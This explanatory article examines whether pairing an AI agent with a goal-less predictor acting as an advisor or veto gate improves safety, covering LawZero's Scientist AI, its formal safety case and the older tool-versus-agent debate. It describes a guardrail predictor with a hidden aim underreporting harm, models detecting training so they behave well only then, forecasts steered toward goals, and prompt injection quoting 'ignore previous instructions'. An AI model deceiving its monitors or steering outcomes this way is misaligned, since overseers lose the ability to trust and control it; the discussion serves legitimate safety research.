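# Is an AI agent safer when it consults a predictor that has no goals?

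## What is being compared: an agent alone and an agent with a predictor

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, observes the results and acts again. Many current agents consist of a language model (a program that produces text) with access to tools, so they can send emails, query databases and run code without a person approving each step. Because some of these actions do irreversible damage, researchers have looked for ways to check actions beforehand. One proposal is to pair the agent with a predictor, a second system that has no goals and only estimates probabilities, including the probability that a given action will cause harm. The agent, or the software around it, consults the predictor before each action.

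The predictor without goals descends from the "oracle AI", a hypothetical superintelligent system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design. Work of that period mostly assumed a finished superintelligence, possibly with flawed goals, and asked how to contain it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later revived the oracle, but aimed to train a system that never acquires goals. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and co-authors, 2024) derived upper bounds on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,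 2025) presented the fuller proposal, called "Scientist AI", and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build it.

### Forecasting an outcome and bringing one about

From here on, a *predictor* is a system that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Given the text of a report and the statement "publishing this would reveal a named person's illness", it might return 0.9. An *agent* chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them.

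Agents and predictors differ in degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of LawZero's design, measures agency by how much a system can do, how intelligent it is, and how far it prefers some outcomes to others. LawZero tries hardest to remove the last of these, goal-directedness. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to sort documents into "private" and "clean" is not, provided its score depends only on the probability it gave to the right label. If its designers count one of the labels double, though, it does have a preference on this definition. Weighting a predictor towards "harmful" to make a safety check more cautious would therefore give it a preference too. Caution belongs outside the predictor, in the rule that sets how much predicted harm is too much.

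A *goal-less* predictor is one whose answers nobody has selected, in training or afterwards, for their effects on the world. Suppose two predictors have the same evidence about the report, and it supports a probability of 0.9. One returns 0.9. The other returns 0.2 because its training favoured answers that let the report go out, as a low number does, so it is not goal-less. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. Such a predictor doesn't make errors for the sake of their effects, but the paper states that it can still be wrong because of thin data, a bad starting assumption or too little computing power.

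A predictor without goals can still represent the goals of others. To predict whether an agent will try to slip the names back into a report after a reviewer has removed them, it must represent what the agent is after and how it plans. In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his organisation, Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The psychologist describes the sociopath's aims but does not choose the description to serve them. (Real psychologists have careers and reputations to look after, so Bengio's model is an idealised, selfless scientist.) The predictor can also forecast its own influence. It may estimate that a warning from it would delay the report by a week, as long as the prospect of the delay does not change the warning.

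Whether anyone can build a predictor without goals is a separate and disputed question. Even if someone can, other people can add goals from outside. A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, under the definition of Fornasiere and colleagues. But if someone prompts it with a description of a person who has an aim, then carries out whatever text it produces, the whole system behaves like an agent, because the people whose writing it continues were agents.

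### One report, four ways of deciding

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology (2026), compares agents with and without predictions. In one case from the paper, an agent must publish an aggregate report, which should contain only totals and averages, but its draft still contains private identifiers. The paper's three experimental settings correspond to no predictor, advice and veto. Giving the predictions more control did not steadily improve safety.

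Without a predictor, the agent looks at its situation and picks an action. It may notice the identifiers and remove them. If it does not, it submits the draft, and only the publishing system's rules could then stop the identifiers from being published.

Under *advice*, the agent can choose whether to call a prediction tool. If it does, it submits its proposed action and receives a forecast, here a warning that the draft needs redaction. In symbols, an agent π in situation x proposes an action a, the predictor W returns a forecast r = W(x, a), and the agent chooses its final action π(x, a, r). Because the agent makes the final choice, it can redact the draft, ask about another version, or publish the original despite the warning.

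A *veto* adds a gate G, which turns the forecast into permission or refusal. The gate intercepts the request to publish, obtains the forecast, and blocks the action if the predicted harm is too high. The draft then stays where it is, and the agent receives the reason. The agent may submit a redacted version, which the gate checks from the start as a new action. This can repeat until the run reaches its limit on checks and revisions. Somebody also has to decide which actions the gate examines and what happens when the predictor fails to respond, and these choices matter a good deal.

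The predictor supplies a probability, but the people who run the system set the threshold for how high a probability is tolerable, so it is a little loose to say that a veto puts the predictor in charge. At a threshold of 1, the gate would never block anything. What happens after a refusal is also a design choice. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues mention falling back on a simpler system that stays within narrower bounds, or passing the case to a human.

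The remaining arrangement, an *agent built from predictions*, has no separate agent to check. Ordinary code (the *scaffold*) lists possible actions, queries the predictor about each, and carries out the one that scores best. For the report, the list might include publishing the draft unchanged, publishing it with the identifiers removed, and holding it back. The scaffold would query how likely each option is to give readers the figures they need and how likely it is to expose someone, then take the most useful option whose risk falls below a limit. The predictor may still have no goals, but the combination is an agent because it selects actions for their expected outcomes. Its goal is whatever the person who wrote its instructions put in them.

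The 2025 paper from Bengio's group lists this arrangement among the dangers because a user could turn the predictor into an agent, perhaps without meaning to, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding the new observations back in. The same paper later suggests that an agent made from the predictor, with safety checks attached, might be a good starting point for stronger guarantees than a veto over someone else's agent can offer. The two passages are compatible if the arrangement's safety depends on the checks.

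| Arrangement | Who starts the check | Can the agent skip it? | What controls the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | Nobody | There is no check | The agent |
| Advice | The agent | Yes | The agent |
| Veto | The gate, for every action on its list | No | The gate, through the forecast and the operators' threshold |
| Agent built from predictions | The scaffold | There is no separate agent | The scaffold's rule for choosing |

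In every row, the environment's own permissions still apply after that last step. An account without the right to publish cannot publish, whatever the agent chooses or the gate allows.

In ordinary English, an agent that consults a predictor is free to disregard its answer, which is the arrangement in the second row of the table. Most of the proposals describe the third row, where the agent has no say. Bengio, for example, describes checking whether an action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether predictors help comes from people having different rows in mind.

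### Safer than what?

The comparison is between what the same agent executes on the same task with and without the predictor. A draft that the gate blocks does no harm, however bad it is. If a redacted draft is executed in its place, all of that draft's effects count, including any information it reveals months later, so the comparison has to cover the whole run and its aftermath.

The agent alone also has safeguards. Zhao and colleagues left the agent's own reasoning, its tool restrictions and the environment's permissions in place in every condition, and compared each agent's performance with and without predictions. The predictor's measured benefit therefore excludes anything those safeguards would have caught without it.

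Harms differ in how likely they are and how severe they would be. Bengio and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper that an unlikely event can deserve as much concern as a likely one if it is severe enough. If a predictor stops ninety small leaks but misses the one that exposes a witness to the person she testified against, it may barely reduce the overall harm. A gate that refuses every report would score well on both likelihood and severity because it leaks no names, but it would also get no work done. Safety figures therefore mean little unless they are reported with the share of work completed.

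An invented example shows how the same predictor can prevent more harm with a veto than by giving advice. Suppose the agent alone would publish identifiers in 20 runs out of 100, and the predictor flags 80 percent of the harmful drafts it checks (its *risk recall*). Under advice, suppose the agent asks about 10 of those 20 drafts, receives 8 warnings and heeds 6, so 14 leaks remain. Under a veto, the gate checks all 20 drafts and blocks 16, so 4 leaks remain. Both results assume that every replacement draft is clean and that the agent is as careful as it was alone. The second assumption may not hold, because an agent that leaves the checking to the predictor might propose more than 20 harmful drafts.

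Whether the predictor has goals affects this arithmetic mainly through the 80 percent figure. A predictor with goals might do well on routine drafts but fail on the ones where failure serves those goals, and its average recall would hide this. That is a serious reason to want a predictor without goals. But evidence that a predictor is safe by itself is often poor evidence that an agent using it acts more safely, and the reverse is also true. The formal argument of Bengio and colleagues in 2026 concerns the probability that training produces a predictor that, with its own safety check in place, would be dangerous because of goals it had picked up. It explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. A predictor could fully satisfy that argument without making an agent any safer, because the agent might never consult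 it.

The predictors in Zhao and colleagues' experiments are ordinary language models, by default the same model as the agent, and nobody claims that they are goal-less in Bengio's sense. The results are therefore direct evidence about what happens when an agent and a predictor work together, but only indirect evidence about what a goal-less predictor would achieve. Bengio's short-term plan also relies on adapted language models, so these imperfect predictors are the relevant kind for now.

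### Where the bad draft could stop

A designer could intervene at three points to try to keep the identifiers from being printed. Each is a candidate for the *safety boundary*, the point where an unsafe action is meant to stop.

If the boundary lies at the prediction, the report stays private because the predictor correctly estimates that publishing would expose someone, and because something acts on that estimate. A veto is this kind of boundary, even though its gate operates at the moment of publishing. The gate only compares two numbers, so it makes the wrong decision if the forecast is wrong.

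If the boundary is in the agent, the agent never puts forward a draft for publication with names in it. It has been trained or designed to remove the names without any outside check, or to stop and ask when it is unsure.

Some safeguards block an action when the agent tries to carry it out. The publishing tool might reject any file that contains an identity number, or the agent's account might be unable to publish until a person approves. Because these rules don't depend on the agent's motives or anyone's forecast, they work equally well if the agent is careless or scheming, or if the predictor returned 0.01 when it should have returned 0.9.

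A filter for identity numbers would pass the draft if it had no names or identity numbers but still included a table of illnesses by village in which one row counts a single resident. Anyone who lives in the village could work out who that resident is. To catch this, the agent, a predictor, or the person who signs off has to judge what readers will do with the table.

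## The view that an honest predictor with a veto makes action safer

Checking the village table means predicting how likely it is that someone who lives there will recognise the one resident in that row. Once a system can predict this, a line of code can prevent the harm by refusing publication when the probability is too high. Predicting may take a great deal of knowledge and reasoning, but it does not require a preference about how things turn out. So a checker could be as intelligent as the agent it checks without becoming a second agent for people to worry about. Bengio and LawZero base their case for the veto on this argument.

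The argument matters most for very capable agents, which could get around a less capable guardrail. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards. This requirement is a problem with today's training methods. Developers first train a language model to imitate writing by humans, who have goals, including staying alive. They then reward the model for answers that evaluators approve of, so the model is shaped partly by how its answers affect readers. Bengio's group thinks that both stages can produce goals that nobody specified. If so, a guardrail trained this way could share the faults it is meant to catch, and would become more dangerous as it became more capable.

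They propose building an AI that is intelligent but has no goals. They argue that removing any one of the three components of agency (intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness) should prevent most losses of human control. Scientist AI's ability to act is also restricted to returning a probability, in case training it without goals does not fully succeed.

In the 2025 design, a *world model* generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it explains them. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the weighted theories. The averaging guards against overconfidence. Suppose a theory with 90 percent of the weight implies that a new industrial process is harmless, while another with the remaining 10 percent implies a 50 percent chance that it will poison a river. A system that used only the first theory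 would put the risk at zero. Averaging gives 5 percent, which may well be high enough for a refusal.

The group planned to begin by further training (fine-tuning) an existing frontier model to estimate risks. Its longer-term aim is to train a predictor from scratch. The formal safety case of July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is about this second predictor.

### Learning from people without imitating them

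Such a predictor still has to learn most of what it knows from human writing, which is full of lies, mistakes and ambitions. To address this, Bengio and colleagues sort every record into one of two kinds before training, a process they call *epistemic contextualization*. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when. For example, the dataset records as fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but not whether the claim is true.

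The truth of the claim becomes a *latent variable*, something that nobody observes directly and the predictor has to infer. Whenever a record contains a claim, training must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations of why somebody made it. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of unconnected people wrote about it in different languages. Because one fact can explain so much, facts should, on this view, dominate what the predictor learns. The predictor would then use human writing as evidence about the world, whereas a language model learns to continue the writing.

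A veto depends on this distinction. If an agent attaches a note to its draft report claiming that it has removed all the private identifiers, the predictor should not treat the note as proof that it did. Once contextualized, the note is evidence that the agent wrote those words, and a dishonest agent would have written them too.

A predictor can treat a claim as evidence without treating it as fact. Suppose, in an invented example, that the odds that a compound is toxic start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, and that a laboratory reports toxicity four times as often for toxic compounds as for harmless ones. A report of toxicity from that laboratory multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. A second, independent report from an equally reliable laboratory raises them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If the second laboratory copied the first one's result, its report should add almost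 nothing, and information about who wrote what and when helps the predictor detect the copying.

This way of updating is Bayes' rule, and it also defines the training target. The designers start with a fixed dataset D_n of n contextualized records and a *prior*, P_0, which spreads probability over a vast range of causal theories and gives more to those with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the dataset gives the *posterior*, P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n), which raises the probability of theories that explain the records well. For a statement y in a context x, the trained predictor Q should return Q(y | x) ≈ P_n(y | x).

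Nobody can compute the posterior, P_n, exactly, so training adjusts an approximation, Q, to minimise a measure of error, J(Q), that is zero if Q equals P_n and positive otherwise. Each question then has one right answer, which the prior and the records fix before anyone asks it. That leaves no room for choosing an answer because of its effects, which is what honesty means here. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but only more or better data brings P_n closer to the truth.

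For a veto, the worst mistake is to be confident that a harmful action is safe. The paper defines such mistakes as failures of *epistemic caution*. At one setting of the definition, Q fails if it gives less than 5 percent to something that deserves more than 10 percent on the evidence, or more than 95 percent to something that deserves less than 90 percent. The paper proves that, as training continues, these failures become vanishingly rare among the questions that come up in use. The result depends mainly on the assumption that Q converges on P_n for those questions. Q could still stay overconfident on unusual questions.

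All of this depends on contextualization, but the paper gives only requirements for it, not a finished algorithm. The process must treat most sources as communication acts by default. According to the paper, it will probably make occasional errors, to be handled with checks on the data and more frequent abstention. Still, sorting most of human writing this way requires good judgement about what counts as a verified measurement. If the process systematically mistook one kind of claim for measurement, the predictor would treat those claims as settled facts.

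### Training that gives no credit for consequences

Careful data would not be enough if training rewarded the predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict how the team will do. He can predict a defeat and then throw the game. A predictor whose answers influence events could also make its own forecasts come true, and training that scored its deployed forecasts against what happened would reward it for doing so.

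*Consequence-invariant training* forbids any part of training from favouring a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. This applies to the error measure, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice of which saved version to release. It therefore rules out learning from users' approval and keeping whichever version predicted best after deployment. If a deployed predictor's warning leads a company to cancel a product, the cancellation may be used only to train a later predictor, as an ordinary record in a larger dataset. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, because training can penalise it for misjudging an outcome, though not for causing one.

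Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Imagine swapping possible futures for others that are equally probable under the prior, while leaving the past alone, and call such a swap σ. Let ν be the probability distribution that describes training. Training is consequence-invariant if each step from one predictor to the next is as likely after the swap as before it:

ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))

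Training that favoured one future over its equally probable counterpart would break this equation. The paper proves that the posterior has the corresponding symmetry, so its answers favour neither future. The paper does not require this symmetry of a partly trained predictor, which will by chance make errors that favour one future over the other.

The paper's toy example shows how the symmetry can prevent a predictor from steering towards a goal. A marker moves left or right along a line, and publishing a forecast that it will go right changes the probability that it does. A predictor with a goal could move the marker to position 5 by biasing its forecasts to the right whenever the marker is below 5 and to the left whenever it is above. But swapping left and right produces equally probable futures, so a predictor with the symmetry must have opposite biases at mirror-image positions. If b(z)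 is its bias to the right at position z, then b(−z) = −b(z). Steering towards 5 from everywhere would require a bias to the right at both 3 and −3, which would violate this equation.

Steering towards 0 is still possible because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. The paper notes this gap. It does not work out how many useful symmetries a realistic harm would have, and it says that the formal condition is hard to check from a predictor's answers alone. The condition's exact relation to the plain-language ban on rewarding consequences also remains open.

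### The rule for withholding an output

Something still has to act on the forecasts. In LawZero's design the scaffold does this, and any preference about outcomes has to appear in its code as a written criterion that people can audit. (The scaffold also deals with self-fulfilling forecasts, by looking for an answer that would still be correct after its release.)

The guardrail is the main criterion. Designers choose a harmful event H and describe it in ordinary language. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it obtains two forecasts from the predictor: the probability of H if the answer goes out, p_release, and the probability of H if the system abstains, p_abstain. It converts both to *log-odds*, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and takes the difference:

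Δ = logit(p_release) − logit(p_abstain)

A negative difference counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns the symbol "noprediction". Designers would check an agent's action by comparing it with a cautious alternative.

LawZero describes a user who enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the statement a 55 percent probability and estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to a designated harm. To complete the calculation, suppose the chance of harm is 2 percent if the user gets no answer, and α is 0.5.

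- With release, logit(0.30) = ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85.
- With abstention, logit(0.02) = ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −3.89.
- The difference is Δ ≈ 3.04, well above 0.5, so the user gets no answer.

Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by 21. The threshold allows a factor of less than about 1.65 (e to the power 0.5), which would raise a 2 percent risk to roughly 3.3 percent. The calculation doesn't use the 55 percent, because the guardrail's decision is based on the effect of releasing an answer, not on whether the user's statement is true.

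The decision depends heavily on the baseline risk. If the user could easily find the recipe elsewhere, the risk without an answer might already be 28 percent. Then Δ would be about 0.10, and the scaffold would release the answer despite a 30 percent chance of harm, because the answer would add very little to the risk. Conversely, an answer that raised the risk of a pandemic from one in a million to two in a million would give Δ ≈ 0.69, and the scaffold would withhold it. This bias is sensible for anyone who mainly fears rare catastrophes. However, to avoid infinite values, the rule replaces any probability below some small number ε with ε, so it cannot register an increase that stays below ε.

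The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which is false for an agent halfway through landing an aircraft. Bengio and colleagues accept that agents need a conservative default action, and that the threshold needs separate analysis when inaction is risky.

LawZero intends the guardrail for other developers' systems as well as its own. In its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban says that Scientist AI would examine another AI's history as well as its actions and responses.

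### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

A predictor with a hidden aim could defeat the guardrail by returning low estimates of harm whenever that served its aim. The main theorem of the safety case puts a limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, over the whole period of its use behind its own guardrail, the log-odds of H are more than A_safe higher than if the system had abstained every time. The designers choose the limit A_safe. Bengio and colleagues calculate both log-odds with the posterior P_n, so a danger for which the data contain no evidence does not count.

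Training involves chance, because the network starts from random values and meets the records in random order. At any step t, then, there is some probability that the current predictor is dangerous. The theorem bounds it:

ν_t(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training. Counting them among all randomly initialised networks would make them look too rare, since nearly all of those networks are useless. Predictors are therefore sorted into narrow *loss bands*, each holding predictors with about the same error J, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. To illustrate with invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most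 a thousand times as common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate either factor for a real system.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In the paper's example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. For H to occur, the predictor would have to approve 100 harmful turns of conversation with each of 100 users, making 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

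The paper includes this only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because errors in a neural network can share a cause. A predictor that had learned to underrate slow psychological harm might get all 10,000 turns wrong, and if one predictor in a hundred had that bias, the share would be 1 in 100. An appendix gives a more careful geometrical argument that dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows. That argument also weakens if a network can drift towards the harmful errors without much increase in its loss.

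The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Since no training signal favours dangerous predictors as such, they could become more common only by accident, for example if the gradients happened to lead towards them. Training must also include a minimum share of questions about harm, so a predictor that underrates harm has a higher error. This is why LawZero claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. One proposed test is to check whether gradients and other quantities that guide training can distinguish stand-ins for dangerous predictors from other, equally accurate predictors. If they can, C_bad may be large.

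The proof itself is short. Write ν_t(B) for the probability that the predictor is in band B at step t, and add up over the bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) × ν_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × ν_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, which gives the result. The hard part is the premise that C_bad is modest, which the authors argue is plausible but do not prove.

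| Step in the safety case | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The posterior treats equally probable futures alike | Proof |
| Confident errors become rare as training continues | Proof, assuming that the predictor approaches the posterior |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, assuming a limit on how far training favours dangerous predictors |
| R_shell is small | Informal argument, plus proofs under further assumptions about geometry |
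| C_bad is small | Informal argument |
| Facts dominate the predictor's explanations of human writing | Informal argument |
| The guardrail is adequate if the predictor matches the posterior | Assumption |

Even with a perfect predictor, the assumption that the guardrail is adequate could fail, because the guardrail checks one release at a time and small permitted risks can accumulate. Take the 2 percent baseline and the threshold of 0.5 again, and suppose that ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4. Each answer passes, but if their effects simply add, together they raise the log-odds by 4, which increases the risk from 2 percent to about 53 percent. The authors suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among the releases, but a designer would first have to establish how the separate risks combine.

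A simpler result is available to readers who doubt the argument about C_bad. If the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, then the guarded system becomes safe in the limit. The theorem is meant to cover the finite period before that limit, when training might produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches a safe one.

### What the safety case leaves out

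The theorem addresses the danger that a predictor develops a goal of its own and lets harmful actions through to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues name several other dangers that the theorem does not address, and any of them could cause a veto to fail.

- An honest mistake can open the gate, for example when the data contain nothing relevant to a new kind of attack.
- People can misuse an honest predictor, for instance by asking it which of several dangerous plans would work and deploying it without proper safeguards.
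- An attacker can plant instructions in text that the system reads, a technique known as *prompt injection*. The authors expect contextualization to help, since "ignore previous instructions" would become a record that somebody wrote those words. They leave the defence to future work, and it would not protect against attacks on the contextualization process itself.
- Several predictors may interact. The theorem covers one at a time, and the authors do not know whether its protection survives when they work together.
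- The theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, including one that uses it to check an untrusted agent.

The paper also leaves the choice of H to people. A guardrail that checks for deaths will not block a leak of medical records unless someone adds such leaks to the description of harm.

The theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds, which matters for LawZero's main intended use, blocking the actions of other people's agents. It would give reason to think that the guardrail is not itself working towards the harm, but not that it is right about the actions a particular agent proposes. This limited assurance is still useful, because engineers can test a guardrail that has no goals for errors and leave a margin for them in the threshold. The margin has to be wider if the agent is looking for the same errors.

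### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which described the honest AI as still under construction in late 2026. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that he hoped this would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the largest commercial models. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* gives the immediate goal as a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and mentions hopes of working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

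The 2026 safety case contains no experiments but proposes several. Testers could ask a predictor whether a claim is true and, separately, whether somebody made it, to see whether it distinguishes the two questions. They could check that its answers stay the same when the questions are paraphrased or translated. They could also train many predictors and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. This search would refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but it could not establish the claim by finding none.

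One published LawZero study tested whether existing language models can recognise *dropout*, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, and random noise added to their internal signals. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such traces to infer that it is in training. A model that could do so might behave well only during training. The study is therefore relevant to the problem Scientist AI is meant to solve, but it does not test Scientist AI itself.

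LawZero has also been gathering resources for larger tests. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which LawZero (2026) described as essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

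A guardrail built on an existing model could be ready long before a predictor trained from scratch, but the theorem would not cover it. Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, because their guarantees depend on training with contextualized data. They do suggest fine-tuning such a model with their objective and data, then measuring whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Developers would have to decide whether to trust this kind of guardrail as they would any other classifier, by measuring how often it catches harmful actions.

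## The view that separating prediction from action only moves the risk

Critics of this arrangement argue that the agent and the predictor act as one system, which has goals even if the predictor has none. On this view, removing goals from the predictor only moves the danger to another part of the system. When the predictor serves as a guardrail, the amount of harm depends on its catch rate, but also on the agent that proposes the actions and on the people who decide how much the agent may do.

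LawZero accepts that the whole system may have goals. In the abstract of the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues note that their guarantees about the predictor do not rule out using it in an agentic system, and they want any agency the system needs to come from the scaffold. People still disagree about whether moving the goals to the scaffold makes anyone safer. That argument is older than LawZero, and much of it dates from a 2012 proposal called "tool AI".

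### A tool that shows its plan and stops

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* criticises the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Its example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route or ask for another. Google Maps doesn't act to maximise anything through the driver's choice, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone.

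Karnofsky described agents and tools as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a dataset D. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose either second step as long as they can separate it from the calculation.

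Unlike a predictor, Karnofsky's tool also searches for the action with the highest score. In an agent built from predictions, the scaffold does this search. One more line of code then either prints the chosen action or carries it out.

Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can leave out the line of code that acts on a prediction. His critics replied that anyone can put it back. He had already considered a version of this objection, that people racing for power would choose to build agents. He answered that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so a theory of how to build friendly agents would not influence them either, and security measures would do more good. This is a reasonable argument about what researchers should work on, but it does not show that people would refrain from turning tools into agents.

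Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, objected to the first step. In the comments on Karnofsky's original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that a faulty search goes wrong in much the same way whether its designers call the program a tool or an agent, and that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool. He did not completely deny that tools might be safer. *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, gives an example that illustrates both points. A program told to prevent human suffering finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The search is equally faulty in a tool and an agent, but a tool's user would see the first plan and reject it.

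That protection covers only faults that a reader can see. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary may omit the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan as attractively as possible. This can happen without deceit, because every plan has more consequences than anyone could read, so some part of the program has to choose which ones to list.

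### When the plan itself is the danger

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in the first of a series of written conversations that MIRI arranged. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so they might understand the world better than people do and still be less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He also compared predicting and pursuing goals to driving red cars and driving blue cars, because a system that has learned to do one very well is close to being able to do the other, even if nobody trained it to.

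Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. He thought it plausible that a non-agentic system could prove theorems at a superhuman level, for a computer to check. He also said that an AI that studies only data it had no part in producing would be less dangerous than one that does active science. LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so it arguably belongs in this less dangerous category. But Yudkowsky could think of no way to use such a system to save the world, by which he meant stopping every other developer from building an AI that destroys it. Someone who only wants to check reports and emails doesn't need a system that can do that.

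*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) is a debate about AI systems that state plans and leave people to carry them out. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had summarised Yudkowsky's position as saying that the plan itself is risky. If the search that produced a plan aimed at the wrong goal, and nobody understands the plan, people who follow it can cause the catastrophe themselves. Yudkowsky disowned some of the wording, but he held that leaving execution to people is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough to save the world. His example was a set of instructions for building molecular machines, which would run to megabytes and be impossible for a human to check. He said that plans too weak to have large effects would be harmless, but that an AI limited to such plans would be useless.

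Shah was more optimistic. In a draft opinion to accompany his summary, he argued that an AI would need to be more intelligent to cause disaster if it couldn't carry out its own plans, because a plan would have to be complicated enough that the people following it didn't notice where it led. He thought there was a non-trivial chance that this would be enough protection until AI could help remove the larger danger. His argument gives human review some value, but less as plans get harder to follow.

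One version of the argument involves no agent. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that most plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring them are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. An oracle that reported plans from the top of the list would therefore report dangerous ones. People could inspect each plan and discard the bad ones, but they would have to recognise them, and they might have to read an enormous number of plans before finding a good one.

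Ngo objected in the comments that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, which computers do without endangering anyone. He accepted for the sake of argument that it holds for taking over the galaxy. The dialogue doesn't show whether it holds for tasks between those two, such as founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer or solving the alignment problem. Other commenters proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Ngo accepted that as a description but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and nobody in the exchange had an answer based on measurements.

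LawZero's design adds a machine that reads the plans, which Karnofsky's tool lacked. A predictor as capable as the planner might correctly estimate the harm of instructions that no human could follow, and it could read thousands of them. The argument about dangerous plans is therefore weaker against a veto than against a tool that advises people. But the veto depends on the predictor being right about the particular plans that a powerful search finds.

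### What makes the pair an agent

It would be too strong to say that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its answers. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so if its audience is going to respond differently, it has a reason to choose differently. Imagine a board of directors that has decided to do the opposite of whatever its adviser recommends. An adviser who wants a merger, and who knows about the decision, will recommend against it. A predictor without goals will report the same probability that the merger makes money, whatever the board means to do with the number. (Forecasts that change their own chances of coming true complicate this.)

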